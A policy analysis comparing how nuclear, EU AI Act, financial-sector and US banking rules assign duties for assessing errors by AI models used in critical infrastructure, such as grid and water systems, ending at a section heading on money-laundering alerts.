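Some operators already face binding rules that can apply to AI without mentioning it. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations has long required American nuclear plants to evaluate certain changes before making them. A plant needs the regulator's prior approval if a change would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident covered by its safety analysis. This evaluation is close to a consequence-weighted assessment of a single deployment. The rule covers changes that affect the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis, so it would probably apply to a model that controlled a cooling pump but not to a tool that only searched documents.

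The mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid also require utilities to control software changes on important systems, but those standards are mainly about cybersecurity. A utility could show that nobody had tampered with its AI assistant and still not know how often the assistant recommended the wrong breaker.

### The case for and against a voluntary approach

Supporters of voluntary measures argue that binding rules would slow innovation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. CGTN quotes David Sacks, Trump's choice for AI adviser, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America".

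A more practical argument against detailed rules is that they might soon be out of date, or might require safeguards that suit a bank but not a water utility. CISA officials told GAO that AI and its uses in infrastructure were constantly changing and that there was little historical data on the risks. DHS produced guidance for 16 sectors in about a year with industry's help, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as targeted and practical. The accord's signatories also left open the possibility of turning its terms into law later.

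Critics reply that the White House is asking companies to supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that missed the December deadline would face no penalty under the accord, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

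Voluntary guidance works best for operators that already want to be careful. Letting operators supervise themselves is a particular problem with utilities, which may have too little reason to pay for a careful assessment when customers bear much of the cost of an outage.

GAO's review suggests that a legal duty alone would not be enough either. The agencies were required to report, yet none of their reports fully estimated the risk. A duty on operators could fail in the same way unless regulators also explained how to estimate the likelihood of an error and required developers to share the necessary data.

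## How does EU law divide duties when a general-purpose model becomes a safety component?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the company that supplies the finished AI system, usually the integrator. The model's developer must describe the model to integrators, and the operator must follow the system's instructions and supervise it. An operator that uses an AI office assistant for a safety task can take on the supplier's duties too. The duties of integrators and operators mostly apply only to "high-risk" systems, and start in December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also exclude from this category many systems whose errors could help cause a blackout.

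### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so the same model can be high-risk in one use and not in another. Infrastructure systems qualify as high-risk mainly under point 2 of Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

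The second route covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product.

Point 2 of Annex III does not mention hospitals or banks. Diagnostic software may still be high-risk if it qualifies as a medical device, and software that rates people's creditworthiness is high-risk under another point of the annex. A model that helps run a bank's payment system would probably not be high-risk by either route, even though a whole economy may depend on those payments.

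### The amended definition of a safety component

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now counts as a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

1. It has a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
2. Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

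The first test depends on what the supplier intends, and the second on the consequences of an error. Lawmakers added the explanation of a safety function in the amendment because they thought the old definition might make too many systems high-risk. Under Recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation, efficiency or automation do not have a safety function.

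A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), goes further and does not treat systems used only for non-safety aspects of such tasks as safety components. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so an integrator cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser.

The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst its failure could cause is a cold house or a higher bill.

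The two new paragraphs leave some doubt about whether a risk to property alone makes a system a safety component. Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear whether the term covers an optimiser that could destroy an expensive power transformer but could not hurt anyone.

### When the rules start

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

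Many infrastructure systems will be exempt for longer. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Any of these systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption covers a type of system, so an integrator that lawfully sold one copy of a control-room assistant before the deadline can keep selling that design to other utilities afterward without meeting the new requirements. Replacing the assistant's language model would arguably be a significant change and end the exemption. If so, an integrator might put off an upgrade that would make the product more accurate.

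Lawmakers moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's separate machinery law, and the Commission must add them there by August 2028.

### One model in a water network

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model. An integrator uses it to build a product that reads pressure data from a water network and warns of dangerous changes, and a water company installs the product. If the product is high-risk, the three companies have these duties:

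| Company | Role in the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to integrators (Article 53) |
| Integrator | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risk, test, document, and design for human oversight (Articles 9 to 17) |
| Water company | Deployer | Follow the instructions, supervise, monitor and report problems (Article 26) |

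Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses and the kinds of data used in training. The list doesn't include error rates, such as how often the model misreads a pressure trend. A developer has additional duties if its model poses a "systemic risk", a separate category for the most capable or widely used models.

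Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. But a small system provider may have little power to negotiate with a large model developer.

The integrator's duties are much heavier. Article 9, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the integrator, as the system's provider, to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Since the act defines risk by probability and severity, these duties come close to requiring a consequence-weighted assessment.

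Three things limit what the act's risk-management duty requires. The act sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the safety integrity levels that engineers use. The integrator, as the system's provider, also checks its own compliance, because only biometric systems in Annex III currently involve outside assessors. And Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information. An error will do more harm in a town with no second water supply, for example, but the integrator can't change that and may not know it.

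Articles 10 to 17 add requirements on data quality, technical documents, automatic logs, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The integrator must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, design the system so that staff can override or stop it, and help staff stay aware of automation bias. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggested that awareness may not be enough.

Under Article 26, the water company must use the system as instructed and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must make sure its input data is relevant and representative, keep the logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

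Article 26 doesn't require the water company to estimate how often its staff would miss a false reading or how much harm that would do. The integrator must estimate the risk, but the water company has much of the information needed.

### How an operator becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

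Changing a system's purpose is the easiest way to become its provider by accident. Suppose a water company buys an AI assistant for office work, and its engineers later set it up to watch pressure readings and raise the alarm. The assistant is now a safety component, so the company has to meet Articles 9 to 17 as its provider and Article 26 as its deployer. If the company instead builds the tool for its own use on a developer's model, it is normally the provider from the start.

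The assistant's original supplier then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The amended article requires the original supplier to supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. An operator would need this information to estimate the likelihood of an error.

However, the supplier owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A water company that ignores such a ban takes on all the duties of a provider and has no right to help under that paragraph.

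The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a supplier as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A ban in the terms of service would not count if the supplier's advertising promoted the banned uses. DLA Piper (*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026) describes this approach as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and expects suppliers to find it hard to overcome.

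In that case the office assistant would have been high-risk before the water company bought it, and the supplier would have been responsible from the beginning. Who has to assess the pressure alarm could therefore depend on what the supplier wrote about utilities in its sales brochure.

### Infrastructure is exempt from the rights assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

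Article 27 expressly exempts infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III. The 2026 amendments changed only its provisions on overlap with data protection assessments and on a template for the questionnaire, so the exemption remains.

The exemption from Article 27 has some logic, because a burst water main is mainly a safety problem, not a discrimination or privacy one. But Article 27 makes operators write down the possible harms of a particular deployment before it begins, and the AI Act places no equivalent duty on the exempted utilities. Another EU law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, requires designated energy and water companies to assess the risks to their services at least every four years, but not each time they deploy an AI system.

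### The Commission's directness test

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. In its article *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the compliance software company Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a starting point. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it appears not to have done so by early December.

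The European Commission asks whether an AI system directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure from risks that could injure people or damage property. Systems that detect dangerous conditions, trigger a safe stop or supervise another safety system can meet this test. It excludes systems that only inform staff, organise work or improve efficiency, and those used solely for cybersecurity.

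An integrator cannot avoid high-risk status for a system merely by having a person approve each action, because approval does not change the system's purpose. However, a separate backup system that could prevent the harm counts in favour of not classifying the AI as high-risk.

The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's explanation |
|---|---|---|
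| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Software that adjusts traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Live translation between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff need it to communicate safely |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions |
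| Warning of a possible grid outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Maintenance forecasts for gas pipelines | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The Commission's exclusion of the imbalance forecast is the hardest to defend. The forecast predicts, for example every 15 minutes, how far electricity supply and demand will be out of balance. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the grid operator and electricity traders, affect grid stability and interrupt supply, but it excludes the forecast because the harm would be indirect.

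Some of the other examples are difficult to reconcile. A translation tool that only helps people talk to each other is high-risk, but a system that directly warns a grid control room is not. Anomaly detection on a grid is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it flags anomalies for a person to check, and the same product could easily do both. Translation is the example closest to what language models already do well, so it may be the first use that makes a language model high-risk.

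The Commission defends excluding the outage warning by pointing out that a false alarm would not create an outage. It doesn't discuss missed alarms in that example, although they contributed to the 2003 blackout. Such a warning is one precaution among several only if operators actually look at other information too, and what they look at can change after the supplier has classified the system.

The draft's infrastructure chapter may also be narrower than the law. Under that chapter, a system is a safety component only if it performs a listed safety function, whereas the chapter on regulated products also includes systems whose failure would be dangerous. Article 6(1b), which became law two months after the Commission published the draft, isn't limited to products. A language model that recommends switching steps might fail the Commission's directness test because it only advises. But if it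 wrongly reported to a repair crew that a line was dead, someone could be killed, which is a strong reason to count it as a safety component under the amended act. The Commission will have to address this conflict in the final guidelines.

### Only designated operators count

The Commission would also treat an infrastructure system as high-risk only if the operator using it is a "critical entity", meaning that a member state has designated it under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. McCann FitzGerald points out that the same AI system would not be high-risk at a company without that status.

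This roughly accounts for consequences, since governments designate companies partly by how many people rely on them and how much a disruption would affect other services. An error at a national grid operator usually does more harm than one at a village water supplier.

However, it treats each operator separately. If a hundred small water companies use the same model and none is designated, a shared error could affect as many people as a failure at one large company, even though none of the hundred systems is high-risk.

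The condition also creates a practical problem because governments may keep the designations confidential, so an integrator may not know whether its customer is on the list. The Commission responds that an operator can demand a compliant product in its contract without explaining why, and that integrators can choose to meet the high-risk rules for all their customers.

The Commission excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from point 2 because the directive leaves nuclear matters to other EU law. Point 2 could still cover AI that protects the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

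### Should the category be narrow?

The main argument for a narrow category is proportionality. If the law classed every tool that could conceivably contribute to a blackout as high-risk, integrators would spend much of their effort documenting tools that rarely matter, and authorities would have less time for the dangerous ones. Utilities might also forgo a warning system that is imperfect but better than none.

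A second argument is that infrastructure already has independent protection. If a maintenance model misses a weak pipe but a conventional system closes the valve when pressure falls, regulating the model like the valve's controls would add little safety. Engineers use the same reasoning when they keep AI out of safety functions.

This argument is weaker for electricity, because the protective equipment may not respond to a bad forecast that leaves too few power stations running.

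The narrow category also focuses mainly on physical damage, although the main danger for many infrastructure services is that they stop. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data centre. AI that manages the addresses of the centre's databases would probably not be high-risk, although a fault in that kind of software disrupted many services at AWS in 2025.

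The case for a broader test is therefore stronger for electricity and cloud computing than for gas pipelines with working shut-off valves. The Commission could keep the category fairly small and still apply its test for gas appliances, by asking what would happen if the system failed and whether any independent safeguard would prevent the harm. Suppliers would have less control over the answer than over a statement of purpose, but they would need to know more about each operator's equipment.

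The act covers indirect harm in its definition of a serious incident, which includes AI malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the duty to report such incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems. If the Commission's draft classification stood, the supplier of an imbalance forecast that helped to cause a blackout would not have to report the incident under that rule.

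## Should a model count as a systemic risk because many businesses use it?

A model with many business users could affect society widely, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much harm the model's errors could do to infrastructure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users have access to it, whatever they use it for. Financial authorities in the EU and the UK have better tests for other technology suppliers, because they consider how much depends on each supplier's customers.

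### Two ways into the category

The act imposes extra duties on developers of models "with systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Most models enter this category because of the amount of computation used to train them. If training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a language model as general-purpose above a hundredth of that amount. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission does not accept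 planned safeguards as a reason.

The Commission itself can also designate a model, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, its reach among businesses and its number of registered end-users. The figure of 10,000 business users established in the EU is part of the criterion on reach. Passing that figure does not automatically put a model in the category, because Recital 111 of the act calls for an overall assessment. A model with fewer users can also qualify. The Commission notes in its online answers about AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

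It is less clear whether reach could be enough without advanced capabilities. The act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" or because of its effects on matters such as health and safety. On a strict reading, a widely used model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk. However, Recital 111 presents reach as an alternative to capability, as Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research centre. The act also lets the Commission designate a model for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The developer of a small model designated for its reach would therefore have a serious argument against the designation in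 court, but might not win.

On the strict reading, the reach criterion would add few models, because most models with the necessary capabilities have already passed the computing threshold. The broader reading could cover small models that many businesses depend on, which matters for infrastructure because an operator may prefer a small model that it can run on its own computers.

### No known designation for reach

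As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model as having systemic risk because of its reach. The act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have published one yet.

The Commission may not know which models have 10,000 business users. Its guidelines require developers to notify it when a model passes a computing threshold, but not when one passes that number of business users. The Commission could ask developers for the figures. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

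The Commission can also rewrite the Annex XIII criteria for systemic risk without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which the Commission postponed this work and gave priority to reviewing the computing threshold.

### Customers of resellers and integrators

Many businesses use a model through a cloud service or a finished product, and the Commission's guidelines set out who is responsible for the model in these cases. A developer that offers its model through a cloud service has placed it on the EU market. If an integrator builds the model into a product, the developer normally remains the model's provider unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU. This applies even if the developer supplied the integrator outside the EU. An integrator that adapts a model becomes the provider of a new one only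 if the change is significant, which usually means that the adaptation used more than a third of the original training computation.

The guidelines do not explain how to count business users. Suppose three integrators build products on one model, and each sells to 4,000 firms. The developer has three registered business users if only its direct customers count, and about 12,000 if the integrators' customers count too. The second figure is a better measure of reach, but the developer may not know how many customers the integrators have.

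Röttger and colleagues describe the same problem with counts of people who use a model through a programming interface, since one account may power an app with many users. They propose that companies offering access to models, including resellers and integrators, report each model's active users every month and that the authorities add up the figures. Companies with few users would be exempt. The totals would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues consider this negligible. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would remain difficult to count. A utility can run such a model on its own servers without registering, and Röttger and colleagues reject download figures as a measure of use.

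### Twelve thousand marketing firms and forty operators

Suppose two models were each trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. One serves 12,000 small marketing firms in the EU, and the other serves 30 grid operators and 10 clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms. Only the first model meets the presumption on reach. A developer could supply every national grid operator and every clearing house in the EU and still be far below 10,000 business users. Counting integrators' customers would not help, because there are too few such organizations.

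The table shows what a day without each model might cost. The figures are illustrative.

| Customers | Number | Loss each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms | 12,000 | $300 | $3.6 million |
| Operators with a working backup | 36 | $100,000 | $3.6 million |
| Operators without one | 4 | $50 million | $200 million |

An outage of the infrastructure model costs about 57 times as much as an outage of the marketing model, even though the marketing model has 300 times as many customers. Almost all of the infrastructure loss comes from four operators that cannot work without the model. If those four had backups as good as the others', the total would fall to $4 million, close to the marketing firms' loss. The size of the loss therefore depends less here on how important the customers are than on whether they can manage without the model.

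The Commission could still designate the second model, since the presumption is only one way to show a high impact. But it would first have to find out that the 40 operators use the model, and the developer does not have to tell it.

Counting people instead of businesses would not correct the ranking. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. If each marketing firm had five users and each operator had 50, the marketing firms would have 60,000 users and the operators 2,000. A household that loses power because an engineer followed the model's advice would not count. The researchers deliberately leave out this kind of harm. They acknowledge that models may pose systemic risks in critical settings such as infrastructure, health care and finance, but treat that as a separate meaning of reach.

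### Better ways to weigh users

One alternative is to count only users whose essential services rely on the model. This would exclude marketing firms and most of the office work at a utility. But somebody would have to decide which tasks qualify, which is difficult. For example, the Commission's draft rules on high-risk systems would exclude a forecast of grid imbalances even though its failure could interrupt supply.

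Another factor is substitutability, or how quickly users could replace the model. An operator that can switch to a second model or a manual procedure within an hour would count for much less than one that needs a month. Operators can test this by turning the model off. But substitutability mainly measures the harm from outages. If the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, operators may not realise they need to switch, and another developer's model may make the same mistake.

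A third measure is dependence, the share of a service that would stop or go wrong if the model failed. It is the closest to expected harm but the hardest to estimate. It can rise even if the model gains no new customers, for example when a utility reassigns the engineers who used to do the work by hand.

Developers cannot supply most of this information. Röttger and colleagues assume that authorities will know nothing about the content of people's requests, and a developer may also be unable to tell whether a request comes from a control room or a sales office. Operators would have to report which models they use and for what. The AI Act will produce some of this data, because it requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered at national level, according to the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke. If countries recorded which model each system uses, the Commission could see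 which models several operators share. The registers would still omit any advisory tool whose supplier had classified it as not high-risk.

A simple count of business users takes little effort, a developer can check it, and it leaves less room for argument than a judgment about dependence. It could reasonably remain a reason to examine a model more closely, alongside a second test for models that support essential services at several operators. A handful of operators should be enough to meet the second test if they have no working backup.

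### How financial authorities choose critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They consider what a large failure at the supplier would do to financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Dependence through subcontractors also counts, so supervisors can take into account firms that use a supplier's technology through an integrator. Financial firms must also keep registers of their technology contracts, so supervisors do not have to rely on the suppliers' own figures.

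The supervisors published their first list in November 2025. It named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities and the number and type of firms that use them. A supplier with ten customers could therefore qualify if those customers were clearing houses.

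Britain first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, with oversight from 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

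Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop general-purpose models and are on these lists, but the authorities designated them mainly for their cloud services. No company that mainly develops AI models appears to be on the British list either. As a result, when a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators can examine how Amazon would restore the service after an outage, but they have no similar authority over Anthropic, which decides when to change the model.

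Both regimes also focus on interruptions, but a model can keep running while it misjudges the same risk at 30 banks. The Bank of England has warned about this kind of shared error. Both regimes cover only finance, so in the two-model example they would take account of the ten clearing houses but not the 30 grid operators.

### Would designation reduce the risk?

The main objection to counting users is that a widely used model is not necessarily dangerous. Röttger and colleagues reply that wide use can create dangers of its own, even when the model is not very capable. If a chatbot has a slight political or cultural bias, for example, each conversation may do almost no harm, but millions of them could shift public opinion. They consider such risks less severe than those from advanced capabilities but "almost certainly" real already. This is a good argument for counting users when the concern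 is bias, but it does not make the count a good measure of risk to a power grid, where one user can be enough to cause a disaster.

The count could also include small developers. A start-up might offer a free writing assistant and attract 10,000 registered businesses, most of which try it once. The act's presumption depends on how many businesses have access to the model, even if few use it regularly. Röttger and colleagues would instead count users who make more than a minimum number of requests each month, and suggest that reach might matter only when it extends to millions of people. They also warn that designating widely used but weaker models could burden more companies and distract regulators from the most capable models. The Commission can avoid the worst results by declining to designate a harmless model. If it does designate one, the developer must wait at least six months before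 asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

It is also unclear whether the extra duties would do much about ordinary errors. Röttger and colleagues examined a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for developers and found that some duties, such as protecting a model's weights, were relevant mainly to dangerous capabilities, while most of the others were general enough to cover risks from reach. Protecting the weights would not stop a model from naming the wrong breaker. A developer could test how often its model makes that mistake, but only if it knew that grid operators use the model and what they ask it.

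Incident reporting is the duty most likely to help. The Commission uses the same definition of a serious incident for designated models as for high-risk systems, so indirect harm counts. Designation could therefore require a developer to report a blackout to which an imbalance forecast contributed, even though the rules on high-risk systems would not cover it. Reports from several operators could also reveal a shared error. But the developer can report only the incidents it learns of, and the act may not require an operator to tell the developer about an incident if the operator's tool is not high-risk.

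## How do banks check a model they did not build?

Banks can rarely see how a supplier built its model, so they test it on their own cases, monitor its performance, and limit what they use it for. American supervisors have expected this since 2011, so banking is probably the longest-running example of users checking other companies' quantitative models. But in April 2026 the supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance, and a language model is harder to check than the models they originally had in mind.

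### The guidance of 2011

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look suspicious. Model risk management is how they test, approve and monitor these models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published joint guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

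SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a spreadsheet that adds up loans.

Validating such a formula had three parts. The bank checked the formula's conceptual soundness by examining the builders' method, data and assumptions. In outcomes analysis, it compared the formula's estimates with what happened. If the formula gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 20 should default, and 60 defaults would suggest something was wrong. In ongoing monitoring, the bank repeated these checks while it used the formula, because borrowers and markets change.

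SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from reviewers who understand the model, are independent of its builders and have enough influence to get it changed.

A bank that bought a model still had to validate it. The supplier was supposed to provide evidence about the model's design, testing and limits, and the bank was supposed to compare the model's results with its own outcomes. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the outputs changed, or compare the model with others. The bank also needed a plan in case the supplier withdrew the model.

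Banks spent heavily on validation, documentation and specialist teams as a result, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Nobody has published a count of the bad models they stopped, but they certainly missed some. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 came out, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new risk model for a trading portfolio run from London. The bank's own investigation later found that staff operated the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look less risky. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.

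### The revision of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model covers only "complex" methods. It keeps effective challenge, the three parts of validation, and the principle that a bank should validate suppliers' models, though it gives less detail on how to validate those models.

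SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The agencies' account of model risk is close to the argument for weighing errors by their consequences. A model's risk depends partly on its complexity, data and assumptions, and partly on its "materiality", meaning how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. Similar models can therefore pose different risks at different banks, and an accurate model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it. A bank that uses a model for a new purpose should consider analysing that use and reviewing its controls, even if the model has not changed.

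But the agencies put generative and agentic AI outside the scope of SR 26-2, in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional machine learning, so it applies to a bank's fraud-detection model but not to a language model that explains the fraud alerts to staff. The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded tools through its own risk management.

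In a May speech, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve (2026) said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time. The exclusion has some justification, because checks designed for numerical estimates do not fit written text very well. But a tool's novelty is also a reason to check it more carefully. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that bankers must still address the risks.

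In April the OCC also promised that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They do not appear to have issued it by early December. They made a similar request in 2021, before today's language models. The nearest thing to an industry reply is the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), which answered a separate government request. The trade group wanted the government to clarify how guidance on models and suppliers applies to AI, and to let banks share supervisory information with suppliers where necessary so that suppliers could help answer examiners' questions.

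### Duties that still apply

Banks had mostly managed AI through model risk management and third-party risk management, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking*. Third-party risk management covers outside suppliers, including AI developers, and the exclusion in SR 26-2 does not affect it. Under interagency guidance from 2023, banks should keep an inventory of their suppliers and oversee most closely those that support critical activities.

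The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 and later extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would drop the category of critical activities and focus on how likely and how large the harm from a supplier could be. Examiners would defer to a bank's reasonable judgment about that harm. A bank could also decide that other factors make up for information a new supplier cannot share, which would make it easier to buy from a developer that reveals little about its model.

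The proposal defines a higher-risk supplier as one whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, seriously harm the bank's finances. Read literally, this definition covers outages but could miss wrong answers from a supplier's model. The proposal, like the 2023 guidance, would not be binding. Banks would still be liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities, and laws on money laundering, lending and safe banking apply regardless of which tool a bank uses.

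The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its own examiners whose title is the administration's term for all AI. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse increase. The OCC suggests classifying risk by those consequences, by how much authority the AI has and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

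This is the clearest statement of consequence-weighting in American bank supervision, but it creates no duty. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks. The framework does tell them what examiners may ask about, including how banks test models that give varying answers or that a supplier keeps updating.

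Three American regulators have already questioned banks about advanced AI, including whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

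How far examiners can press a bank is in dispute. In August the OCC and FDIC told them to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the regulators to scrap recent limits on supervisory criticism because the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

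### A language model that summarises money-laundering alerts

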